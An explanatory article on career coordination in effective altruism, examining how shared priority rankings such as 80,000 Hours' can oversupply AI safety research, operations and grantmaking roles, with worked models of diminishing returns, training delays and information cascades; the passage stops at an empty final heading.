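# Career coordination when many people follow the same priority rankings

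## How a shared ranking can send too many people to the same job

Career coordination is the question of how people who share an aim should divide themselves among the jobs that serve it. It becomes pressing when many of them take the same advice, as in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of helping others. Its members usually turn for career advice to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that ranks world problems and career paths and advises people on high-impact careers. A priority ranking is a published ordering of problems or paths by how much good one more person would do there. It can be correct when it is published and still send too many people to the same job, because the good one more person does depends on how many people are already doing that work.

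In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) describes itself as part of the EA ecosystem, though its audience is now much wider than the movement. It focuses on risks from advanced AI. On its home page, *We’ll help you find a role that shapes the future*, it reports that its community has over 500,000 people and that over five thousand people have had a career call with its advisers.

Its 2026 problem ranking starts with power-seeking AI systems, meaning AI that gathers power while pursuing goals that conflict with human values. Extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict and factory farming follow, in that order. AI has ranked first since 2016. The last big revision, explained in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), moved AI-enabled power grabs close to the top.

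The list of career paths has changed more. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours still ranked eleven paths by expected impact, assuming a person suited each one equally well. AI governance came first, AI safety technical research second, and operations, the work of designing and running an organisation's systems, tenth. By June 2026, *Top career paths* had replaced that ranking with a list of more than twenty paths, six of which are labelled "key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. AI safety technical research is still on the list but doesn't have the label. That is equally consistent with the field having filled up and with 80,000 Hours having changed its mind about what the field needs.

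### Marginal value and diminishing returns

Marginal value is the extra good done by adding one more person to a role, given those already in it. It usually falls as more people join, because the first ones take the most useful work. This is called diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good an additional person can do, given what the rest of society already does.

The scoring also reflects this idea. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* explains that the organisation redefined a problem's "solvability" as the percentage of it that doubling the resources would solve. If, for simplicity, every doubling solves the same percentage, then growing from 1,000 people to 2,000 achieves as much as growing from 2,000 to 4,000. The second expansion takes twice as many newcomers, so each does half as much. The value of one more person is then inversely proportional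 to the size of the field.

This puts a limit on how much crowding can matter. 80,000 Hours thinks that extra work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable, in expectation, as extra work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. If the lower figure is right, and returns fall as just described, a field would have to grow a hundredfold before the next person did better in education. Crowding is therefore mainly a worry about the choice *among* highly ranked options, where the gaps are much smaller. (All this supposes that the newcomer finds a post. Someone who trains for a field and never gets into it may add nothing at all.)

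80,000 Hours does not want everyone to work on the problems at the top of its list. "If everyone followed our advice, our list would need to be totally different," it writes, adding that this will probably never happen and that most of the world will carry on regardless. That is surely true of the world as a whole, but it is less clear for a small field. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, the effort to give AI systems the right goals and keep them in check. If one in 500 of the organisation's half a million followers moved into that work, the field would double.

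### Two crowds at two conferences

Mathias Kirk Bonde raised this worry in *The career coordination problem*, which he posted on the EA Forum as MathiasKB on 16 March 2019. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had long said that a lack of talented people was the main limit on its hiring. Other AI research institutions agreed, and 80,000 Hours recommended AI research as a top path. At an EA conference in the Netherlands in 2018, Bonde met a surprising number of young people planning careers in AI research. Some were switching from unrelated subjects to a master's degree in machine learning.

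Then operations was declared the bottleneck. 80,000 Hours released podcasts and articles about it, and Bonde heard that the operations workshop at the next London conference drew so many people that the organisers added a room. *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*, the list in use at the time, included operations management, AI policy and AI safety research among its ten paths. Bonde had met more than a hundred early-career effective altruists, but he could think of only one who was set on improving institutional decision-making.

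Bonde argued that many of the people who follow a recommended path will need years to become useful, and that the shortage will last until then. If advisers keep recommending the path throughout the shortage, more people start down it every year. When the shortage ends, those still in training will compete for the same few jobs. Bonde saw this as a symptom of 80,000 Hours' success in getting people to act on its advice. He asked the organization to publish what it knew about people's plans, but it did not take up the project.

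This evidence is thin. Bonde attended only one of the two conferences and heard about the other, and a full workshop doesn't show that a profession is full. But he does describe two possible mechanisms. People may choose at the same time without seeing one another's choices, or they may choose in sequence but take years to arrive. The remedies differ, so it helps to work through an example of each, using invented numbers.

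### Everyone chooses at once

A hundred people with identical skills choose between research and operations. The *n*th person to enter research adds 100 − *n* units of good, and the *n*th to enter operations adds 60 − *n*. The first researcher adds 99 units and the first operations worker adds 59. A ranking based on those two figures correctly puts research first.

If all hundred people follow the ranking and become researchers, the total is 99 + 98 + … + 0 = 4,950 units. The last person to arrive adds nothing, but would have added 59 units as the first person in operations. The average researcher still accounts for 49.5 units, so the field looks healthy to anyone who judges it by the average.

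With 70 people in research and 30 in operations, research produces 4,515 units and operations 1,335, for a total of 5,850. No other split produces more. The seventieth researcher and the thirtieth operations worker each add 30 units, while the next person in either job would add 29, so moving one person from either job to the other would reduce the total by one unit.

If the same people instead choose in turn, each seeing how many have already taken each job, the first 40 all pick research. At that point the next researcher and the first operations worker would each add 59, so people alternate from there and the remaining 60 divide evenly. This puts 70 people in research and 30 in operations, without anyone planning the split or disagreeing about what either job is worth.

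Between full sight of the numbers and none there is a useful middle ground. Suppose the ranking's publisher revises it only now and then, and everyone follows the latest edition:

| When the publisher revises the ranking | Research / operations | Total good |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 / 0 | 4,950 |
| Once, after 50 people | 50 / 50 | 5,450 |
| After every 25 people | 75 / 25 | 5,825 |
| After every person | 70 / 30 | 5,850 |

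In this example the loss equals the square of the number of people in the wrong job, so it is 900 units when 30 people are misplaced, 400 when 20 are and 25 when five are. Because small errors cause little loss, a ranking that is only roughly up to date can avoid nearly all of the loss.

People can split up well without seeing each other's choices. If all hundred know how many of them there are and how fast the values fall, each can pick research with a probability of 70 per cent. The split will usually miss 70/30 by a few people, which loses 21 units on average. The damage in the 4,950 case comes from stale or hidden information about the size of the crowd, not from agreement on the values, since everyone agrees in every row of the table.

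Whether a shared ranking causes this problem also depends on how many people follow it. With 40 followers or fewer, the initial ranking gives the best possible answer and never needs revising. *A public choice take on effective altruism* argues more generally that thinking at the margin poses no problem while the movement is small. Six months before Bonde's post, 80,000 Hours had itself warned in *Doing good together* against assuming that everyone else's actions stay fixed. It argued that thinking at the margin is still right, provided that it accounts for how other people will respond.

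### Training takes years

Choosing in turn does not help when people start a job long after they choose it. Suppose 30 posts are open, training takes three years, and 20 people start training each year for as long as they see vacancies.

The first 20 people start training in January of year one. A year later all 30 posts are still empty, so another 20 start, and 20 more start the year after that. No one finishes until the end of year three. By then 60 people have trained or are training for 30 posts, so half of them will not get one.

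The oversupply can get worse. After the first cohort fills 20 of the posts, ten remain open, so anyone looking only at vacancies still sees a gap. A fourth cohort then starts, which makes 80 people for 30 posts. Enrolment stops a year later, when the second cohort fills the last ten.

Current information about vacancies doesn't help the people in this example, because they need to know the number of vacancies minus the number of people already in training. If they used that number, 20 people would start in the first year, ten in the second and none in the third. One reader made much the same point in reply to Bonde, saying that 80,000 Hours already weighs supply against demand when it ranks careers, but that new supply takes years to appear and the organisation can see only part of it coming.

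Economists use a "cobweb" model to describe how too many students can end up training as engineers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates it with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand jumps, and wages rise because new engineers need about four years to train. Students enrol in response, and when they graduate, complaints of a shortage give way to talk of a glut. The cycle depends on students judging by current wages, as 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* (2015) explains. The model may overstate how short-sighted students are, since Ryoo and Rosen (2004) found in *The Engineering Labor Market* that a model of partly forward-looking students fits the American data reasonably well.

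Followers of a ranking may be worse off than engineers in one respect. Engineers' wages fall without anyone's decision when there are too many graduates, whereas an option drops in a ranking only when somebody revises the ranking. At 80,000 Hours, a "point person" makes that decision after gathering opinions inside and outside the organisation, according to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*.

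### What has to be true for the flood to come

Both examples rest on assumptions that can fail in real careers, such as that people are interchangeable. Real applicants differ, and 80,000 Hours itself thinks a person may have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that fits them better, so two readers of the same ranking can rightly end up in different jobs.

The training example also fixes the number of posts at 30, the assumption critics have most to say about. Another reader suggested to Bonde that people might consider making the pie bigger before working out how to cut it better. If employers add six posts a year, there are 60 by the end of year five, and all three cohorts find work. But 20 new people arrive each year, so growth on that scale only delays the surplus. New posts also need money and managers, which may be just as scarce. Two of the paths that 80,000 Hours now labels key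 bottlenecks, grantmaking and scaling organisations, directly address these constraints. A third, AI safety fieldbuilding, brings in more people and so adds to the surplus unless the number of jobs grows too.

The number of posts also depends on where one looks. Koehler (2019), in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*, argued that most people's best options lie outside explicitly EA organisations. If she is right, a queue for a few dozen well-known jobs is weak evidence that the wider field is full. 80,000 Hours' staff told Bonde at the time that AI policy and technical safety could both absorb many more people before returns fell sharply. That is a factual claim about how quickly returns fall. If they fall slowly, so that the *n*th researcher adds 100 − *n*/10 units, all hundred people are right to follow the ranking into research.

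The harm from a surplus also depends on how long people take to change course. If 30 surplus researchers can move to operations within a few months, the community soon recovers the 900 units it was losing each round. The National Academies expect moves to take a long time when changing fields requires serious "retooling" or when people do not know which fields are opening up. Much also depends on whether the training is useful elsewhere. *The career and the community* (2019) urged most effective altruists to spend their first working years building career capital, meaning skills and other assets that are useful later, instead of going straight to EA organisations. People who follow that advice lose less if a particular gap closes before they reach it.

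Entrants from outside the community could steady the market for AI safety jobs if they watch vacancies closely. Engineers from abroad, who can arrive within about a year, have made the American engineering cycle faster and its wage swings smaller, according to the National Academy of Engineering. But outsiders also make it harder to count the candidates. 80,000 Hours' staff pointed out to Bonde that effective altruists are a small share of the relevant people in some of the organization's priority paths. If the community trains exactly 30 people for the 30 posts while 20 outsiders prepare for the same jobs, there will be 50 candidates, 20 more than the community expected.

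## Talent gaps in AI safety and the case for publishing them

In a February 2026 EA Forum thread, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a job-seeker asked why 80,000 Hours kept calling for more people when each new post on its job board seemed to draw hundreds of applicants with elite credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied that applicants often have great credentials but lack the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a role demands. An organisation can also need more people but have nobody free to manage them.

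A talent gap is a role for which employers cannot find enough people able to do it well, however many apply. When organisations lack managers or money instead, hiring is limited by their absorptive capacity, the number of new people they can manage, train and pay in a given period.

A job with 400 applicants might stay empty because only three could do it well and all three took other jobs, or it might have 40 capable applicants, 39 of whom are turned away. A rejected applicant can't tell which has happened from the number of applicants. Both seem to occur. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reports anecdotes from the field that many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. But in 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently*, a staff member recalls rejecting several qualified candidates for every person hired.

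The 2024 survey of the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who lead EA organisations, gives a rough estimate of the value of one more good applicant. Respondents valued the gap between their first and second choice of hire at a median of $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones, according to a reader's comment on Ball (2025), *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* The means were roughly twice as high because some respondents gave very large figures.

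Ball, who had applied for about 25 roles that year, did not trust the survey, partly because only seven people had answered. Another reader calculated that an employer who values the second choice about a third less than the first should be as happy with the first choice working three and a half days a week as with the second working five. That difference seems too large for most jobs. Hiring tests are also noisy, so a rerun with different questions might produce a different first choice. The survey is decent evidence of how much employers care about getting their first choice, but weak evidence of how much better that person would be at the job.

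Barnes's critics objected to the public message, though they did not deny that managers are scarce. The original poster replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally pick whoever needs the least supervision, and that "we need more people" then misleads the other 299. The poster argued that if management is the constraint, funders should pay for managers and training, and contrasted these employers with technology companies during the Covid pandemic, which hired fast and trained people who weren't perfect fits. Another reader compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city without mentioning that it will run out after 50 customers.

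The Covid comparison is the weaker of the two, since a company with thousands of managers can take risks on individual hires that a team of ten can't. The restaurant complaint seems right, because a problem can need more people even when the employers working on it have no room for most applicants. 80,000 Hours' "key bottleneck" labels partly indicate which kinds of people are in short supply, but not how many more are needed.

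### Too few people to supervise the newcomers

Most of the evidence concerns technical research, which many people enter through fellowships, selective and usually paid training programmes that last some months. MATS is one of the best known. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations told him they had too few senior researchers to mentor juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops, so employers wait for recruits who need almost no supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with a candidate. Some larger organisations could supervise more people but had internal limits on headcount.

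Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations, and few of the interviews dealt with governance. MATS also has a stake in the findings because it supplies these employers with fellows. Still, it has little reason to invent the finding that employers can't absorb its trainees.

A hypothetical example shows how a shortage of supervisors can limit hiring. Fifty senior researchers each supervise four juniors, filling all 200 junior posts. Each year, one junior in ten becomes senior. After a year, there are 70 seniors and 280 junior posts, of which 180 are still filled and 100 are open. If fellowships produce 300 graduates that year, 200 of them will not find a post. An extra graduate would add no work, whereas a senior researcher hired from outside would open four more posts. Openings grow by 40 per cent a year, so by the fifth year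 there would be enough for that year's 300 graduates, but nearly 500 earlier graduates would still be waiting.

The real supply of juniors is large. Zurek, who gathered what she could find on hiring in late April 2026, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships this year. That is at least twice the 1,000 or so people who, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, work on AI alignment and control, although not every fellow is headed for that work. She found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. At MATS the rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Such rates overstate how hard it is to get in somewhere. A person who makes ten applications, each with an independent 3 per cent chance, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one place. (The chances are not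 really independent, since programmes look for similar things.)

Zurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. So even at entry level, too few applicants meet the programmes' standards, though those standards may be at fault. Reviewers facing thousands of applications have little time for each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so some of the rejected applicants were probably good enough.

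MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay found a similar share among more than 600 alumni of several programmes. His data cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he had to judge case by case what counted as AI safety work. Both figures describe earlier fellows, so they can't show whether employers will hire the 2,000 or more who finish in 2026.

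Shared rankings probably lengthened this queue. 80,000 Hours still placed AI safety technical research second among its career paths in September 2025. But AI was also becoming famous, which would have drawn applicants without any ranking, and nobody has separated the two effects. Fellowships then added to the queue by training juniors faster than the field produces supervisors. The shortage of supervisors limits how many juniors the field can absorb, and a better ranking of careers would relieve it only by attracting people who are already experienced. Prospects for juniors may get worse, since Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it.

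### Operations, fieldbuilding and policy

In operations, too, the scarcest people are senior staff such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff. Zurek bases this on unpublished data and five interviews she conducted. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but most candidates are only one or the other. A vacancy at this level can delay several other hires, because a growing organisation needs someone to run its recruitment, finances and contracts.

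Fieldbuilding, such as running fellowships or advising donors, demands even more knowledge of AI safety. Zurek thinks there are almost no ready pools of candidates outside the community. When a reader questioned this, she said that people with the right experience exist but are very hard to find. Another reader still found the claim astounding, given that environmental, labour and religious movements have tens of thousands of people in such roles. It is unclear whether the field lacks candidates or has not looked very hard for them.

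Training programmes seem to be a large part of the cause. In August 2025 Clay counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships. Only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants. He argued that someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be outstanding at government work or advocacy, but never gets the chance to show it. His count is now out of date. Zurek came in through a fieldbuilding track at the Astra fellowship, and she mentions a new residency for generalists.

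Clay imagined two candidates for a senior management job: a researcher who had risen to manage others, and a technology manager with an MBA who had discovered AI safety in mid-career. He thought employers unfairly favoured the researcher. A hiring manager defended the preference, saying they had trained technical people to manage but could not give the MBA holder enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, recalling that they had taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an EA organisation and that all of them had dropped out.

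This is a good argument about people who direct research. It doesn't apply to finance or legal work, for which organisations already hire from outside, and it doesn't explain why so few programmes train operations staff. Another of Clay's readers suggested this is because bad research by a novice mostly wastes a mentor's time, while bad operations work can hurt the whole organisation. If so, employers have reason to refuse trainees, and more fellowships would help only if someone agreed to take the risk.

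The rankings are hard to blame for this shortage. 80,000 Hours was already recommending operations when Bonde feared a flood of entrants. Applicants did come, but the field still lacks senior operations staff. Students who chose operations in 2018 have had time to become heads of operations. Either few of them stayed or demand for senior staff outgrew their numbers, and no published data show which.

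Critics also suspect that employers create part of the gap themselves. One participant in the February thread, drawing on many conversations with mid-career professionals, said that a couple of years in EA-type roles can count for more in hiring than much longer experience in bigger jobs elsewhere. Employers could test whether this preference is justified by comparing how both groups perform once hired. Until they do, a reported shortage of "senior people with context" reflects both the labour market and what employers will accept.

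Evidence on policy work is thinner. Teichman's interviewees reported a lack of candidates with inside knowledge of how government works, which people gain mainly by working there. Zurek counts 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships. Most have plenty of applicants, but at least a few left places empty. Requirements for nationality, security clearance and living in Washington or Brussels shrink the pool further, and career rankings can do little about them.

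### Grantmakers and the money from Anthropic

Grantmakers find and assess projects for foundations to fund. Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* argued that the field leaves good grants unmade because it has too few grantmakers. Zurek, citing Hazell, puts the worldwide total at 30 to 60. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* appealed for people to apply to Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. He wrote that it routinely hires fewer grantmakers than it planned to and had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

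The blogger Scott Alexander replied that such appeals lead thousands of bright people to apply and then be told that none of them is suitable. He had stopped passing the appeals on to friends. He also named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and wondered why a funder with money to spend needed more staff to find them. Muehlhauser answered that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, but that Coefficient can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. He said that some organisations were waiting for a review that no one had time to do, while others were seeking a wider range of donors or could use more money only in ways that fell below Coefficient's funding bar.

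Another reader estimated that there were about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each, which doesn't look like a shortage. A Coefficient grantmaker thought 1,400 was too low and the ratio was irrelevant, because much of the job is now designing new projects and recruiting founders for them. The reader was not persuaded, and suggested that if money is plentiful, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves. Part of the disagreement is about how closely to check each grant, since a funder that checks less needs fewer staff but makes more mistakes.

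Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 has raised expectations of greater demand for grantmakers, but no published figures yet show foundations hiring more of them as a result. Three days after the listing, Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the company's seven co-founders had pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

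Demand was rising before the offering. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published in August, called for "dozens of new grantmakers" after several funders said they feared being unable to handle the money. The article discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move at least $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. At that rate, an extra $1 billion a year would require roughly 10 to 33 more grantmakers, on top of the 30 to 60 now in the job. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects about $40 billion a year in new giving if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That figure covers American philanthropy for all causes, and the share that would go to AI safety is unknown.

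Hiring more grantmakers may only shift the shortage to the founders and managers that projects also need. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) argues that no philanthropic field this young, with so little capacity to absorb money, has successfully handled such an inflow. Foundations are also limited in how fast they can grow, though less than one might think. Zurek reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year and that Coefficient's technical safety team tripled.

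### Publishing who is aiming at which path

In 2019, Bonde proposed that 80,000 Hours publish how many people were pursuing each path. A staff member replied that the idea had been exciting for a month or two, until the problems became clear. One was that the people who come for advice do not represent effective altruists in general. 80,000 Hours had discussed adding a question to the movement's annual survey, but there was no room left for it.

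The larger objection was that a count of intentions is only a small part of what is needed to estimate the good that one more person would do. 80,000 Hours wanted to weight the count by seniority, dedication and likelihood of success. It also wanted the same figures for people outside EA, some idea of how fast returns diminish, and the time each group needs to become useful. Without these it would not know how to interpret the results, and it had found that poor data can mislead people.

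Suppose, for example, that a survey finds 400 people aiming at research and 40 at operations. Operations looks neglected. But if one in ten of the would-be researchers succeeds, there are 40 of them for, say, 50 posts. If half of the operations group succeeds, there are 20 for ten posts. Readers who followed the raw count would leave research, which is short of people, for operations, which already has too many.

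A reader answered that data with proper caveats may still be better than none, since people can adjust their beliefs only slightly in response. But the same reader worried that many people trust 80,000 Hours so much that they might ignore the caveats, so the survey team or a private individual might be a better publisher. This seems a fair compromise. People already guess at the numbers from whom they meet at conferences, as Bonde did, and a rough count of several thousand people is unlikely to be less accurate.

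Publishing a gap can also draw too many people into it. If 200 people read that operations is short of 20, and all of them switch, there are 180 too many. Publishing the number of people already in training alongside the number of vacancies would help with the delay described earlier, but it wouldn't stop readers of the same edition from all responding at once. They would need to know roughly how many others are reading, so that only about one in ten switches. Frequent updates would also limit the damage. Grantmaking could show whether this happens, since 80,000 Hours has now told a very large audience that grantmaking is short of people. Capable candidates whom no foundation has room to hire would be evidence of an excess, but a rise in applications alone would prove little.

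80,000 Hours' staff had also told Bonde that AI safety had room for many more people, so training for it would be worthwhile even if many others did the same. Much of this forecast has held up. 80,000 Hours estimates that all donations to AI safety in 2017 came to about $9 million, while Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025, and most of the earlier fellows who have been traced found work in the field. The forecast looks less accurate for a junior researcher starting out in 2026, who may do valuable work if hired but faces a shortage of supervisors. It is hard to score because it gave no numbers or dates, and it concerned how useful more people would be, not how quickly organisations could take them on.

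Seven years later, the basic figures are still missing. Zurek found no reliable estimate of how many people worked full-time on AI safety in 2026, and almost nothing public on hiring needs at governance organisations or at foundations other than Coefficient. She also wanted to know whether incubators lack good founders, whether the field has enough leaders, and how employers expect their needs to change as AI improves. Her information came largely from MATS and Coefficient's grantmakers, and she had been in the field for only four months.

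Employers could provide some of this missing information without asking anyone about career plans. A staff member at Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find jobs in animal protection, reported under Ball's post that employers had to readvertise 18 per cent of about 380 "high impact" roles between 2021 and 2024, against 2.5 per cent of other roles. The comparison is a little circular, because the high-impact group partly consists of jobs needing skills already known to be scarce, but it is at least based on what employers do rather than what they say. AI safety organisations could go further and publish, after each hiring round, how many people applied, how many met the required standard, how many received offers and how many roles went unfilled. A rejected applicant could then tell whether 3 or 40 of the 400 applicants had been good enough.

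## Copying other people's career choices

Better figures on vacancies would do little to help someone who chose a path because their friends did. People often call this herding, but *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that even economists use the word in several ways. In career choice, it can mean that people looked at the evidence separately and reached the same conclusion. It can also mean deference, which is adopting another person's or organisation's conclusion without checking the reasons for it, or imitation, which is choosing a familiar job for its status or security.

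People may apply to the same fellowship for three different reasons, which look alike from outside but affect when they would change course. Those who agreed on the evidence will move when the evidence changes, and those who defer to 80,000 Hours will move when it revises its list. Those who want a job their friends recognise may stay put even if they privately think another job would do more good.

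### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people do best to ignore their own research because other people's choices outweigh it. Suppose that people choose in turn between AI policy and pandemic prevention, that one path is better for everyone, and that both have room for everyone. Each person's private research points to the better path two times in three. Each person can see what earlier people chose but not why, and follows their own research if the evidence is evenly balanced.

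Suppose each person's research is wrong one time in three. The first person follows their own research. If the second makes the same choice, their research must have supported it too, because otherwise they would have chosen the other path. Say both choose AI policy, and the third person's research supports pandemic prevention. With two findings for AI policy and one against, AI policy is the better path two times in three, so the third person should follow the others. But the first two are both wrong one time in nine, and then everyone after them is wrong too.

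The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have chosen AI policy whatever their research showed. Everyone after them also chooses AI policy regardless of their own research, so the hundredth person sees 99 people in AI policy but has evidence from only two. If the first two disagree, which happens four times in nine, their findings cancel out and the process restarts with the third person. Counting these restarts, the crowd settles on the wrong career one time in five, whereas a majority vote on all hundred private findings would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

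These people know how little the later choices reveal. Eyster and Rabin's *Rational and Naive Herding* studies naive people, who treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's own information. A rational newcomer who sees twelve people in AI policy should put the odds in its favour at four to one, since only the first two choices carried information. A naive newcomer doubles the odds for each of the twelve and gets 4,096 to one. If a finding against AI policy is then published, and it is no better than a single person's research, the rational newcomer will rely on their own findings again, while the naive one will remain almost certain that AI policy is the right choice.

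A cascade can therefore put everyone on the wrong path even though places are unlimited. Crowding wastes effort even when the ranking is right, as when all hundred people became researchers in the earlier example. Publishing how many people are on each path helps with crowding, but it can make cascades worse because readers may take a large number as a recommendation.

Crowding can also help to correct a cascade. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) models options that become less attractive as more people choose them. When the popular option gets crowded enough, the people whose own findings favour the other one switch first, which reveals what they found. If private findings are right two times in three, public confidence in either option can't pass 80 per cent without crowding. If people would accept an option they know to be worse to have ten fewer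 people ahead of them, confidence eventually settles above 96 per cent, though occasionally in the wrong option. This depends on people noticing the crowd before they commit, which they don't do if they start three years of training while posts are still empty.

### When a trusted adviser goes first

Everyone can see a published ranking before they choose, which gives it more influence than any single person's choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that public information only slightly better than people's own can leave a group worse off. If an adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and each reader about 67 per cent, every reader should follow the adviser. But then nobody can learn from other readers' findings, and the group is right 70 per cent of the time instead of the 80 per cent it would have reached without the adviser. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, guarded against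 this kind of deference by having its judges vote in reverse order of seniority, so the juniors spoke before they knew what their elders thought.

An adviser who is right nine times in ten, however, is worth following, so whether to defer depends a good deal on how much more the adviser knows than the reader. Joey Savoie discussed this in *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), published by Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people found charities. He wrote that he often talked to highly involved effective altruists who still deferred on which cause to work on and which career to choose. He argued that people should defer less as they learn more, just as someone who has spent thousands of hours working on cars relies less on a mechanic than an ordinary driver does.

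Savoie added that experts have less of an advantage on questions of value. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, is a good guide to saving lives, but it is much less sure how to weigh lives saved against higher incomes. If only a few people think for themselves, only a few can notice what the movement has missed. He concluded that anyone choosing a career mainly for its impact should research the options properly rather than just take one from the top of a list.

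Savoie's evidence is personal conversations, which he did not count, and invented cases. In one of these, Sally has worked in EA for years and knows of promising projects that most people have missed. She still splits her donations between the movement's funds because she assumes that full-time grantmakers know better. That does seem a waste, but only because Savoie made her knowledge part of the story, and an invented case can't show how common her situation is. His point about values is stronger, and it applies directly to rankings of world problems. Specialists can study how likely an engineered pandemic is, but they have no special authority on how much the suffering of farmed animals should count.

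*Dangers of deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) discusses how deference affects a group. People who copy an opinion don't get the reasons behind it, so they can't tell when new evidence should change their minds. People who expect to defer anyway have less reason to learn. The group counts the same evidence several times, and its members make the same mistakes and leave many worthwhile possibilities unexplored. These problems get worse when people choose whom to defer to by how many others already do.

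Benson-Tilsen offered arguments but no data. The naive followers in Eyster and Rabin's model make the same double-counting error. Theory also supports the claim about learning. If private research takes even a little effort, the second person to choose should do none, because it could only confirm the first person's choice or leave the evidence balanced. Everyone then copies the first person. But no model can show whether AI safety in particular explores too little, which also depends on what mix of careers the whole community needs.

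Three years later, Benson-Tilsen gave an example from AI safety in *The problem of graceful deference*. Many people in the field had deferred to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Benson-Tilsen thought this had led them to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AI with general human-level abilities. He wished that when people asked him in, say, 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he had answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", instead of giving a theoretical justification. This is first-hand evidence of deference, but from only one person.

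Wei Dai, who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, replied that anyone planning a whole career in AI safety could have become an expert on these strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that each question would take a career to master, and that he certainly couldn't have done it when he was starting out. Dai's standard seems too high for a student but about right for someone ten years into the field, which is roughly what Savoie recommended.

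### Status, security and familiar employers

In *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems* (29 June 2020), Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote that many people who wanted to improve the long-term future were too focused on a handful of explicitly EA or AI-related organisations, which could not take on thousands of people any time soon. He was not sure why, but noted that these organisations were very visible online and that 80,000 Hours had talked about them more in the past. He added that working with people who share one's worldview is fun, and that a job other people find impressive feels safe and legitimate. He feared that the result was too little independent thinking and many fruitless applications.

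Most of these reasons have little to do with deference, and some would affect a person who had never read a ranking. A job at a well-known organisation is also a quick way to show strangers at a conference that one is committed, and those strangers may be deciding whom to help or work with. Paid fellowships add financial security. A person who follows these incentives may be acting sensibly even with no view on which problem matters most.

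Wiblin presented the clustering as his impression. He cited more than 370 openings on the 80,000 Hours job board, many at places readers might not have heard of. This shows that alternatives existed, but not that people ignored them. One reader pointed out that a narrow focus would make sense if a few organisations accounted for most of the impact.

Wiblin's post contains some evidence against blaming deference. 80,000 Hours had recently listed 17 more problems and 13 more career paths, and had for some time been encouraging people to look beyond the obvious employers, so readers who simply deferred to it would have spread out. If they did not spread out, status and convenience are likelier explanations, unless readers were still following its older advice.

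Similar pressures may affect what people work on within AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, based on interviews and quotations, describes a field in which funders and researchers often share offices, friends and partners, and research gathers in a few clusters. One cluster is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is going on inside an AI model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, pointed to more practical attractions, including free pizza, students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund.

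Hendrycks described something close to deference, while Saphra and Wiegreffe described incentives. Many of the newcomers may also have judged for themselves that the work was promising, but quotations can't show how many did. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its own interpretability research in the week the article appeared. Correlated choices are dangerous because a change like that simultaneously affects everyone who followed the same leaders.

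### What people say influenced them

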